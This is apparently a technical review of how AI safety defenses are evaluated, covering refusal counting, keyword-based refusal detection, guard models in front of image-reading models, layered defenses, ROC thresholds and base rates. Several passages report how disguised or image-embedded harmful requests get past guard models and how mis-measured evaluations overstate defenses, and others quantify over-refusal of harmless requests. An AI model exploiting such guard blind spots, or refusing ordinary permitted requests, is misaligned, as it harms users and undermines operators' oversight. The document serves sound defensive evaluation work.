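| How refusals to judge count | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 2.4% / 0% | 28.1% / 1.5% |
| As hazard warnings | 83.2% / 37.6% | 83.0% / 8.0% |
| As clearances | 0.4% / 0% | 6.6% / 1.4% |

Which row to use depends on what a deployed system would do when the model declines. The second row applies if the system would stop the plan, and the third applies if it would go ahead. The first row describes neither system because it leaves out 63% of Sonnet's cases and 46% of Opus's. In a smaller test on 200 of the same sequences, refusals removed 47% of Sonnet's cases and 45% of Opus's.

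The missing cases are also far from random. Opus declined 76% of the toxins but only 7% of the controls, so its refusals distinguished the two groups better than its verdicts did. However, Mahaboob Ali and colleagues caution that refusing hazardous sequences more often does not show that the model recognized the hazard.

The third model, Haiku 4.5, judged all 844 sequences and cleared every toxin. It flagged only one sequence, a harmless one that it rejected for containing invalid letters, although the letters were valid codes. The scoring rules count this as a false positive, but it is a technical failure. In the smaller test, the researchers captured no response from DeepSeek for 65 of the 200 sequences. Its 12 false positives are 18% of the harmless sequences it judged, or 12% of all the harmless sequences. The study therefore records refusals, missing responses, technical failures and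 scored answers separately.

BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, but it can also flag a plan for human review, and a count of refusals leaves those flags out. The sample is less varied than its size suggests, because 280 of the plans differ only in the name of the gene. The 95% upper bound on the true refusal rate is 1.03% if all 288 plans count as independent, but 63% if only the three underlying templates do.

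### Recognizing a refusal in text

When a model writes its own refusals, the evaluator has to recognize them, and a common shortcut is to search for telltale words. Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026), in *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, audited this method in their earlier work on models that read both images and text. Some of the defenses they tested were safety instructions added to each prompt. One told the model to think through whether the request was harmful, illegal or unethical before responding.

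Models often wrote that a request was not harmful, illegal or unethical before answering it. But the list of refusal words included "harmful" and "unethical", so the scorer counted these answers as refusals.

Among 28,000 responses to harmless questions, the keyword rule flagged 7,532, or 27%, as refusals. Using a language-model judge, the researchers estimated that about 138 were real refusals, or 0.52% of the usable responses. The keyword count was 54.6 times that estimate. The rule also missed 27 of 31 direct refusals by the system because they contained none of the listed words.

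The errors do not cancel out when an evaluator compares a defended model with an undefended one, because 90% of the flagged responses that the judge considered real answers came from setups that used the think-it-through instruction. The echoed safety words make such a defense look more restrictive than it is on harmless requests, and they can make it look more effective than it is on harmful requests, where they count as evidence of safety. A combination of two safety instructions raised the keyword safety score in 27 of 32 comparisons on harmful requests, but the surviving records don't show how much of the rise was real.

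The estimate of 138 is rough. Nutfullin and colleagues had 580 pairs of duplicate labels from the judge, and agreement within the pairs was 95% overall but only 18% on which responses were refusals, so differences between individual defenses are unreliable. Still, the judge's errors could explain a gap this large only if it had missed nearly all the real refusals, and there is no sign of that in the duplicate labels.

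Empty responses can distort the count too. The old scoring rule treated them as safe, and three of the models had returned nothing on harmless questions because the test software formatted their prompts incorrectly. Under that rule, a model that failed on every request would get a perfect safety score. Zhang and colleagues count empty responses as refusals in *0%, 45%, or 99%* because a provider's filter may have removed the text. That is reasonable when a filter is the likely cause, but an evaluator should check the cause and report empty responses separately either way.

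### Which component refused

A guard model is easier to score than the main model because it always refuses with the same message. An evaluator can count the guard's blocks by searching for that exact message and attribute the remaining refusals to the main model. Zhang and colleagues used this method to find how many of a protected system's refusals came from the guard. They tested the guard model WildGuard in front of two open models that accept images, with 100 harmful requests in each condition.

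| What the guard had to read | Guard blocks | Main model refusals | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The attack success rate falls from between 25% and 48% in the second setting to 1% in the third. This drop should not be credited to better detection, because the guard in the third setting had the plain version of each disguised request. No deployed guard could have that, since an attacker who disguises a request doesn't also send the plain version. A typical results table would not show this difference, because it would list the same guard, models and harmful requests for all three settings.

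This mistake is easy to make because benchmarks often store the plain request next to the disguised one, and the standard code for one defense fills every stage from a single prompt field. That defense, which rechecks an answer using a caption of the image, appeared to cut attack success on one model by 63 points. When it received only what the attacker sent, the cut was 3 points and no longer statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues checked the code of several other projects and found similar risks, but no other published result inflated in this way.

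In the first setting, the guard blocked none of the harmful requests in images and none of the 200 harmless ones, so its output did not depend on what the image contained. It blocked all 100 harmful requests when the researchers sent them as plain text.

Whether such a blind spot shows up in the total depends on the main model. With one model, the system refused 100 of 100 harmful requests when its guard could read images and 91 when its guard was text-only. The image-reading guard produced 99 of the 100 refusals, and the text-only guard produced none of the 91. On Pixtral-12B, a more compliant model, attack success was 60% with no guard, 59% and 61% with two text-only guards, and 2% with the image-reading guard.

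Developers can also be wrong about which part of their own system produced a refusal. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş had earlier presented CASCADE's rule engine as the first stage of the full pipeline, so the rise in sensitivity from 61% to 95% seemed to show what the later stages added. But according to the decision records, the pipeline contained a different rule engine. On its own, that engine would have flagged 84% of malicious texts and 53% of harmless ones. The later stages mostly removed its false positives.

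Of the pipeline's 51 denials without the review model, only 24 came from the documented rule, which denies any text whose score passes a threshold. All 24 occurred within the first 48 requests, while a calibration component was still warming up. Twelve malicious texts that the pipeline denied in this period appeared again later in identical form, and it only referred them. The other 27 denials came from a filter meant to check a tool's output. In the test, this filter instead read the first 100 characters of the input and reacted to words such as "password". It produced all 23 denials of harmless texts, including a question about resetting a forgotten password. The false positive rate of 1.51% therefore measures the effect of a misplaced filter and provides little information about CASCADE's ability to detect attacks.

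### The accuracy of combined layers

Developers often add a guard to catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and a guard also catches 900 of the same 1,000. If their errors were independent, the guard would catch 90 of the 100 requests that the model answers, and the pair would miss only 10. But the requests that the model answers are often harder for the guard too. If the guard catches only 40 of those 100, the pair misses 60.

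| | Model would refuse | Model would answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard blocks | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Guard passes | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The pair misses 60 requests, six times as many as independence predicts, and its sensitivity is 94% instead of 99%. The relevant figure is the guard's sensitivity on the requests that the model would answer, which is lower than its overall sensitivity of 90%. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medicine. When two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among patients whom the first missed.

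The general formulas, which *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* applies to tests for a disease of sheep, add a correction for this overlap. If the system refuses whenever either layer flags a request, then

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) − c

specificity = Sp₁ × Sp₂ + d,

where Se₁ and Se₂ are the sensitivities of the two layers and Sp₁ and Sp₂ are their specificities. The term c is the share of harmful requests that both layers miss, minus the share that both would miss if their errors were independent. In the example, c is 0.06 − 0.01, or 0.05, and sensitivity is 1 − 0.01 − 0.05, or 94%. The term d is the matching quantity for harmless requests that both layers let through.

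Some systems, such as cascades, refuse only if both layers flag the request. In that case

sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂ + c

specificity = 1 − (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂) − d.

Suppose the model wrongly refuses 50 of 1,000 harmless requests and the guard wrongly blocks 30, including 20 that the model also refuses. The table gives the sensitivity and false positive rate of each arrangement.

| When the system refuses | If errors were independent | With overlapping errors |
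|---|---|---|
| Either layer flags the request | 99% / 7.85% | 94% / 6% |
| Both layers flag the request | 81% / 0.15% | 86% / 2% |

When two layers share errors, the effect depends on how their decisions are combined. If either layer can refuse, the system lets through more harmful requests than it would if the errors were independent, but it produces fewer false positives. If both must agree to refuse, the system catches more harmful requests than independence predicts, but its false positive rate is more than ten times the predicted one. A cascade can't catch a harmful request that its first stage misses, however good the second stage is.

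The independence assumption can be far from true, as a medical example shows. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analyzed patients who had taken a stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test had a sensitivity of 0.900 and a specificity of 0.901. If the errors were independent, counting a patient as positive if either test was positive should have given a sensitivity of 0.990 and a specificity of 0.811. The observed values were 0.900 and 0.864. The second test found no additional cancers because the one patient with cancer whom the first test missed tested negative again. With only ten cancers in the data, the sensitivity is very uncertain (95% interval 0.596 to 0.982), but the specificity is much more certain because it comes from 1,299 patients without cancer.

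Researchers often assume that different tests make independent errors, partly because manufacturers do not usually report how the errors are related, as *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (2025) notes. The assumption is no safer for AI systems, where stacked monitors also tend to miss the same requests.

The worked example also shows why a guard's share of the refusals is a poor measure of its value. When the guard screens requests before the model, it blocks 900 and the model refuses another 40, so the guard's share is 96%. Yet removing it would raise misses only from 60 to 100. If the guard instead checked only the requests the model had agreed to answer, it would block 40 and its share would be 4%, with the same 60 misses. To find what a guard adds, an evaluator has to compare the system with and without it. In the disguised-request setting, Zhang and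 colleagues found that the guard lowered attack success by 9 to 20 points, a real benefit in three of four cases. When the guard could read the plain request, the apparent benefit was 38 to 59 points.

Measuring the overlap requires running both layers separately on the same requests. In normal operation, a request that the guard blocks never reaches the model, so the logs don't record whether the model would have refused it. The evaluator also needs many harmful requests, because only those the model misses can be used to estimate how well the guard handles such misses. In the example, the model misses only 100 of the 1,000, so the 95% interval around the guard's 40% runs from about 31% to 50%. If the model refused 99% of harmful requests, only ten would be left to test the guard on.

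## Thresholds and ROC curves

Most guard models and probes can score each request, and the developer chooses the threshold at which a score triggers a refusal. At a lower threshold, the classifier refuses more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. A sensitivity of 90% therefore describes a classifier at one threshold. The developer could have reported 60% or 99% for the same classifier by moving the threshold.

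### Building a curve from scores

Suppose a classifier gives five harmful requests scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and five harmless requests scores of 0.80, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. The system refuses every request that scores at or above the threshold.

| Threshold | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
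| 0.90 | 2 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.40 | 4 | 3 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.30 | 5 | 3 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.00 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 100% |

Each row is an operating point. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these points, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis. As the threshold falls, the curve moves one step up each time the system starts refusing another harmful request and one step right each time it starts refusing another harmless one. The plot leaves out the thresholds, so *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* recommends a second graph showing the sensitivity and specificity at each threshold.

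The rates don't change between steps on an ROC curve, so software that draws a sloping line between points can get them badly wrong. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) recalculated the reported error rates of 21 text-similarity classifiers for AI agents, which the original code had interpolated. One classifier's reported false positive rate was 50%, but counting the cases gives 23 of 1,500, or 1.5%.

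The bottom left corner of the plot represents a system that answers everything, the top right corner one that refuses everything, and the top left corner a perfect one. Every classifier reaches the top right corner if its threshold is low enough. The diagonal between the bottom left and top right corners represents chance. For example, a system that refused a random 30% of requests would have a sensitivity of 30% and a false positive rate of 30%.

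Several measures summarize the curve:

- The area under the curve is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. In the example this is true of 20 of the 25 possible pairs, so the area is 0.80. The area is also the average sensitivity over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, including rates that no developer would accept.
- The partial area covers only a chosen range of false positive rates. Between 0% and 20%, sensitivity in the example is 40%, so the partial area is 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08. Dividing by the width of the range gives an average sensitivity of 40%, half the average for the whole curve.
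- Youden's index, which is the same quantity as the "harm gap", is the curve's height above the diagonal. It peaks at a threshold of 0.60, where it is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60.
- The positive likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. At a threshold of 0.60 it is 4, so the system is four times as likely to refuse a harmful request as a harmless one. The negative likelihood ratio, (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, is 0.25.

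At a threshold of 0.90 the positive likelihood ratio is undefined, because the system refused no harmless requests. Five harmless requests are far too few to measure a low false positive rate.

### Systems with a single operating point

A model with trained-in refusal usually refuses or answers without giving a score, so an evaluation yields one point on a ROC plot rather than a curve. One such system is clearly better than another if it has higher sensitivity and a lower false positive rate on the same requests. If its sensitivity and false positive rate are both higher, the ranking depends on how common harmful requests are and how serious each kind of error is.

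An evaluator can also compare a single point with a scored classifier by setting the classifier to the same false positive rate. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues did this with the sequence classifier in BioFirewall. At the 1.5% false positive rate of Claude Opus 4.8's verdicts, the classifier caught 92% of the toxins and Opus caught 28%, although only five harmless sequences scored above the classifier's threshold. In the same comparison for Sonnet 5, with refusals counted as warnings, the classifier caught 99.8% and Sonnet caught 83%. This second comparison is much less informative because the false positive rate was 38%, and almost any good classifier would catch nearly everything at that rate.

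Developers can sometimes recover a score. Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe", but *TWGuard* (2026) uses the probability the model assigns to its first word as a score. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes models trained to begin a refusal with a special token, so developers can set an adjustable threshold on that token's probability. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google's researchers tried nine prompts for a language-model classifier, and the resulting points roughly formed a curve. None of the alternatives beat the original prompt on both error rates.

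A model's stated confidence works less well as a score than its word probabilities. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on the open model QwQ-32B. At a 1% false positive rate and without written reasoning, average sensitivity was 30.6% with word probabilities and 10.0% with stated confidence. Models tend to state a few round numbers, which leaves too few distinct thresholds to choose from.

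### The threshold that costs least

The best threshold depends on three quantities: the prevalence *p* of harmful requests, the cost of a miss and the cost of a false refusal. The expected cost per request is

*p* × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate × cost of a false refusal.

Suppose a developer lowers the threshold slightly, which raises sensitivity by *a* and the false positive rate by *b*. The change saves *p* × *a* × the cost of a miss, and adds (1 − *p*) × *b* × the cost of a false refusal. It is worth making as long as

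*a* / *b* > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false refusal / cost of a miss).

The ratio *a* / *b* is the slope of the ROC curve. The slope normally falls as the threshold falls, because the classifier catches the most obvious harmful requests first. Cost is therefore lowest where the slope equals the right-hand side. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* applies the same rule to choose the degree of liver stiffness at which to treat patients.

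At a prevalence of 0.1%, there are 999 harmless requests for every harmful one. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal, the best threshold is where the ROC curve has a slope of 999 / 1,000, or about 1. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the best slope is about 0.1, and the developer should accept an increase of up to ten percentage points in the false positive rate for one more point of sensitivity.

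The next table applies this to a hypothetical classifier that receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. The unit of loss is one false refusal.

| False positive rate | Sensitivity | Cost if a miss costs 1,000 | Cost if a miss costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (answers everything) | 0% | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 50,100 | 500,100 |
| 1% | 75% | 25,999 | 250,999 |
| 5% | 90% | **14,995** | 104,995 |
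| 20% | 97% | 22,980 | **49,980** |
| 50% | 99.5% | 50,450 | 54,950 |
| 100% (refuses everything) | 100% | 99,900 | 99,900 |

At the higher ratio, the setting with the lowest expected loss turns away a fifth of harmless users, and refusing everything has a lower expected loss than the setting that catches 90% of harmful requests with 5% false positives. Few companies could run a general assistant that way. A developer who believes in a ratio of 10,000 needs a better classifier or has to confine the strict threshold to a narrow domain where harmful requests are more common. Anthropic took the second option when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

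Any choice of threshold implies how much worse a miss is than a false refusal, even if the developer never says so. Youden's index is highest where the ROC curve's slope is 1, and Youden wrote that it treats the two errors as equally undesirable. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this is true only when half the population has the disease. At a prevalence of 0.1%, maximizing the index treats a miss as 999 times as bad as a false refusal. That ratio may be reasonable, but the developer should choose it deliberately.

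Default thresholds have the same problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) evaluates guard models at the standard threshold of 0.5, partly because developers often don't know the share of harmful requests in real traffic. That is a fair reason to use a common setting in a benchmark, but not to deploy a guard at 0.5, since even rough estimates of prevalence and the harm from each type of error are a better basis for a threshold than a weighting nobody chose. Clinical researchers sometimes state the weighting they use. *A machine-learning model for reducing misdiagnosis in heparin-induced thrombocytopenia* weights a missed case of this dangerous drug reaction four times as heavily as a false alarm.

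Google's researchers also stated the weights they used to set their probes' thresholds, which were 50 for the false positive rate on ordinary traffic and 5 for the miss rate on attacks. These weights apply to rates, so they include a judgment about prevalence. If 0.1% of traffic were harmful, they would imply that a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false refusal. An earlier version gave misses a weight of 1, which implies a ratio of about 20 at the same prevalence. With the later weights, the selected probe design missed 8.6% of short attacks, down from 16.7%, but its false positive rate on ordinary short prompts rose from 0.21% to 0.7%.

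The relative seriousness of misses and false positives affects the choice of cut-off only where the scores of harmful and harmless cases overlap. *Sample‐to‐cutoff ratios using Architect HIV Ag/Ab Combo* covers 84,675 HIV tests at a prevalence of 0.10%. The usual cut-off gave 108 false positives and no misses, and a cut-off about 24 times as high gave no errors of either kind. No weighting of the two errors would favor the lower cut-off on those data, although the higher one would need checking on new patients. The study reports a "false-positive rate" of 56% at the usual cut-off, but this is the share of positive results that were wrong. The share of uninfected people who tested positive was 0.13%.

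### What F1 and the area leave out

F1, the most common summary score for guard models, is the harmonic mean of sensitivity (which machine-learning papers call recall) and positive predictive value (precision):

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives).

Suppose two defenses are each tested on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests. The first stops 800 harmful requests and refuses one harmless request, a false positive rate of 0.1%. The second stops 980 harmful requests and refuses 226 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 22.6%. Both have an F1 of 0.888. Out of 100,000 harmless requests, the first would refuse about 100 and the second about 22,600.

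A similar pair appears in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), which tested 14 real guards on 79,331 texts. The paper doesn't list false positive rates, but its "ROC-AUC" is just the average of sensitivity and specificity at one operating point, so readers can calculate the missing rates. The table shows six of the guards.

| Guard model | Sensitivity | False positive rate | F1 | Youden's index |
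|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 84.0% | 46.1% | 0.756 | 0.38 |
| Nemotron Safety | 77.2% | 31.2% | 0.761 | 0.46 |
| Granite Guardian | 68.8% | 25.1% | 0.726 | 0.44 |
| PoliteGuard | 58.7% | 53.7% | 0.578 | 0.05 |
| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | 11.9% | 0.586 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 24.9% | 7.2% | 0.380 | 0.18 |

ShieldGemma and PoliteGuard have nearly the same F1. Yet PoliteGuard, which Intel built to detect impoliteness, is barely better than chance on this task.

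The area under the curve can hide even larger differences. A hypothetical classifier A scores 60% of harmful requests above every harmless one and ranks the other 40% at random among the harmless requests. Classifier B scores 60% of harmless requests below every harmful one and ranks the other 40% at random among the harmful requests. Both have an area of 0.80. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, A catches 60% of harmful requests and B catches 0.25%.

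Real differences are usually smaller but still matter. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), Llama Guard 4 had an area under the ROC curve of 0.913 and Qwen3Guard had 0.897 on the same data. With false positives limited to 10%, Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of the harmful cases and Qwen3Guard caught 69%.

A change to a classifier can improve its average performance but lower its sensitivity at the threshold where it will be used. Chegini and colleagues trained a safety classifier to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Reasoning raised its accuracy, but at a 1% false positive rate its sensitivity was 13.8%, compared with 40.0% when it answered directly. The reasoning pushed scores toward 0 or 1 even when the verdict was wrong. In one case, the estimated probability that a harmless request was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. When many harmless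 requests score close to 1, only an extremely high threshold avoids flagging them, and that threshold also misses most of the harmful requests.

The area under the curve also doesn't show when a fixed threshold stops working. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the underlying language model. Across 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one, while the area never changed by more than 0.006. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the comparison where the rate fell by more than half, the probe's sensitivity also dropped from 74% to 37%, so the system became much more permissive without any change to its settings. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the false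 positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase.

### Should sensitivity come first?

Harsh and colleagues argue that recall should be the primary metric for guard models because missing harmful content is riskier than flagging safe content. They rank all 14 guards by recall, with Qwen Guard first. They also warn that "conservative" guards, meaning those that rarely flag anything, are dangerous. GPT-OSS Safeguard, for example, missed 75% of the unsafe texts.

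One miss can be much worse than one false refusal, but expected cost also depends on how many harmless requests there are for each harmful one, which a ranking by sensitivity leaves out. If prevalence is 0.1% and a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false refusal, Qwen Guard's error rates would cost about 62,100 units per 100,000 requests and Nemotron Safety's about 53,900. At this prevalence, Qwen Guard, which has the highest sensitivity, is the best choice only within a fairly narrow range, when a miss costs between about 2,200 and 3,400 times as much as a false refusal. Below that range Nemotron Safety has the lower cost, and above it refusing everything costs less than using either guard.

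These figures are illustrative, because the benchmark's harmless texts are unusually hard to classify. They all come from one dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, and count as harmless if an automated toxicity score was 0.5 or lower. About 79% scored between 0.3 and 0.5. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer borderline texts, so the guards' false positive rates would probably be much lower there.

Ranking by sensitivity also favors guards with a low threshold. Qwen Guard has three labels, "safe", "unsafe" and "controversial", and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, the guard's sensitivity would have been 46.8% and its false positive rate about 7%, and it would have ranked tenth. This choice doesn't change how well the guard can tell harmful texts from harmless ones.

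Other researchers want to see both errors at a fixed operating point. Chegini and colleagues point out that a classifier that flags 10% of harmless queries would disrupt service for millions of users, and they say deployed classifiers often need false positive rates below 1%. Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier they compared to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how many recorded jailbreaks got past it. Because the refusal rates were equal, no classifier could look better simply by refusing more. The same threshold can give a different refusal rate on other traffic. Two of the classifiers set to 0.1% on WildChat refused 0.038% and 0.073% of production traffic.

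This position has a weakness too, because under the cost formula a fixed false positive rate implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false refusal. In the hypothetical table, moving from a 0.1% to a 1% false positive rate raises sensitivity from 50% to 75%, a slope of about 28. If one request in a thousand is harmful, keeping the false positive rate at 0.1% is better only if a miss is less than about 36 times as bad as a false refusal. That assumption is hard to defend if a miss could help someone build a biological weapon. If only one request in a million is harmful, the limit rises to about 36,000, which is much easier to defend.

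Fixing the false positive rate is a sound way to compare classifiers, but choosing which rate to deploy also requires an estimate of prevalence and a stated weight for false negatives relative to false positives. That weight should differ between kinds of harm, since missing a weapons recipe is far worse than missing an insult. Studies can help by reporting sensitivity at several low false positive rates, so that readers can apply their own weights.

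Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* takes a similar view. It leads with average F1 but also plots sensitivity against specificity. It recommends restrictive guards for uses such as clinical tools and child safety, and permissive ones for uses such as creative writing. Artificial Analysis partnered with NVIDIA on the comparison, which includes NVIDIA's Nemotron guards, but says it conducted the analysis independently. It publishes the prompts it used.

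### How many harmless requests a test needs

Claims about low false positive rates require large samples. If a defense has a true false positive rate *r*, the chance that it refuses none of *n* independent harmless requests is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no refusals:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3 / *n*.

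XSTest, a popular over-refusal test that Artificial Analysis also used, contains 250 safe prompts. A defense that refuses none of them could still have a false positive rate of up to 1.2% on prompts of that kind. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would wrongly refuse 12,000 of them.

| Claimed false positive rate | Harmless requests needed if none are refused |
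|---|---|
| Below 1% | About 300 |
| Below 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| Below 0.05% | About 6,000 |

If the defense refuses even one request, the last figure rises to about 9,500. An evaluator should plan for that, because even a defense with a true refusal rate of 0.01% on harmless requests has a 45% chance of refusing at least one of 6,000. The requests must also be independent, unlike BioFirewall's 288 near-identical research plans.

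Anthropic tested an early version of its classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on 5,000 random conversations from its own service and found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. That is equivalent to 19 conversations, and a count of 19 in 5,000 has a 95% interval of about 0.23% to 0.59%. The sample was large enough to estimate that increase roughly, but it would have been slightly too small to show a rate below 0.05%, even with no refusals.

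Setting a threshold also takes many harmless prompts. With 1,000 of them, a threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on the ten highest scores, and one for 0.1% depends on a single prompt. Shire and Kim therefore split their harmless prompts into calibration and test sets in 1,000 ways and averaged the results. In one comparison, the increase in false positives after a model update ranged from 10-fold to 33-fold depending on the split. To base a 0.1% threshold on even ten prompts, a developer needs 10,000 harmless prompts, plus a separate sample to measure the resulting false positive rate.

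## Why rare harmful requests change the meaning of a refusal

When a system refuses a request, its operator needs to know how likely it is that the request was harmful. This probability is the positive predictive value, or precision. Sensitivity, the probability that the system refuses a harmful request, isn't enough to determine it, because precision also depends on the false positive rate and on prevalence, the share of requests that are harmful.

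### From sensitivity to positive predictive value

Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities:

P(harmful | refused) = P(refused | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(refused).

Every refused request is either a harmful one that the defense caught or a harmless one that it refused by mistake. Adding the two groups gives P(refused), so

positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate).

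Suppose a defense with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99% receives one million requests.

| Prevalence | Harmful requests | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The defense is equally accurate in every row. At a prevalence of 0.1%, however, there are 999 harmless requests for each harmful one. Because the defense refuses 1% of harmless requests, it refuses about ten of them for each harmful one it stops.

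The negative predictive value, the share of answered requests that are harmless, has the opposite problem, because it is high when harmful requests are rare even if the system refuses nothing. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it is 99.995% for this defense and 99.9% for a system that answers every request.

A benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts corresponds to the top row. An operator who assumed that its 99% precision would hold in real use would expect one refusal in 100 to be a mistake. If 0.1% of real requests were harmful, about 91 refusals in 100 would be mistakes.

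Balanced tests also make very different systems look alike. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, reports that at 1% prevalence a single detector had 57% precision and an ensemble of detectors had 13%. With the same error rates, their precisions on a balanced test would be 99% and 94%. The ensemble caught slightly more AI-generated images, but its false positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

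Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, turns the formula around to find how good a test must be. To reach a positive predictive value of α at prevalence π, its positive likelihood ratio (sensitivity divided by the false positive rate) must be at least

(α / (1 − α)) × ((1 − π) / π).

For half of all refusals to be correct, the likelihood ratio must therefore equal the number of harmless requests per harmful one, which is 99 at a prevalence of 1% and 999 at 0.1%. The defense in the table has a ratio of 95. To reach 999 with the same sensitivity, it would have to cut its false positive rate from 1% to about 0.095%. Pollanen also proves that recalibrating the scores, so that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm, doesn't help. Recalibration keeps the requests in the same order, so every threshold has the same likelihood ratio as before. A stricter threshold can raise the ratio,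 but it lowers sensitivity.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect on real data. Their detector scanned stock-index futures for sudden price moves that mark official economic announcements, and they checked its detections against a calendar of announcements. Across three sets of dates, its precision was 100% where every date had an announcement, 91% where 82% did, and 18.3% where 10.5% did. For the third set, the formula predicted 17.7%, while averaging the two higher figures would have predicted 95.5%.

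That prediction used the detector's sensitivity on the third set, which was 66%, compared with 90% on the first. Sensitivity can change with prevalence because the mix of cases also changes. But using the average sensitivity from the other two sets would still have given a predicted precision of about 20%, so prevalence explains most of the drop. The detector's false positive rate was about 36%, which could not have been measured on the first set because that set contained no negative cases.

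### The base-rate fallacy in computer security

People often judge how likely something is from the evidence in front of them and ignore how common it is. Psychologists call this the base-rate fallacy, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1973. In 1999 the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson showed what it means for intrusion detection, the automatic search for signs of a break-in on a computer network.

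Axelsson imagined a modest network that produces one million audit records a day. Two intrusions occur in that day, and each leaves traces in ten records, so only 20 of the million records are evidence of an attack. A detector that catches all 20 and has a false positive rate of 0.1% also raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only 2% of its alarms are real. If its false positive rate is 0.001%, it raises about ten false alarms, and 67% of its alarms are real. Lowering sensitivity from 100% to 70% at that rate reduces the share of real alarms only to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits an intrusion detector more than its ability to recognize attacks does.

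The same arithmetic applies to refusals, but the consequences differ. Security staff who see mostly false alarms learn to ignore them, so low precision eventually lets attackers through. Automatic refusals continue no matter how many are false alarms, so low precision instead means that harmless users are refused, which the operator may never notice.

### How common harmful requests are

The best public evidence on prevalence comes from real chatbot conversations. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains labeled messages sent to a public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) covers a million conversations from the same demo and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations from people who were given free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their conversations. *ShareChat*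 (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains conversations that users of five commercial chatbots had shared publicly. Two automatic tools, OpenAI's moderation tool and the open toxicity classifier Detoxify, supplied most of the labels.

| Source | What was counted | Label method | Share labeled toxic or unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | First messages from users | Four researchers, after an automatic filter | 7.1% |
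| *LMSYS-Chat-1M* | Whole conversations | OpenAI's tool, on any message | 5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | User messages | Either tool | 10.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | User messages | Both tools | 3.7% |
| Yan and colleagues | User messages | Detoxify | 4.1% |
| Yan and colleagues | User messages | OpenAI's tool | 2.9% |

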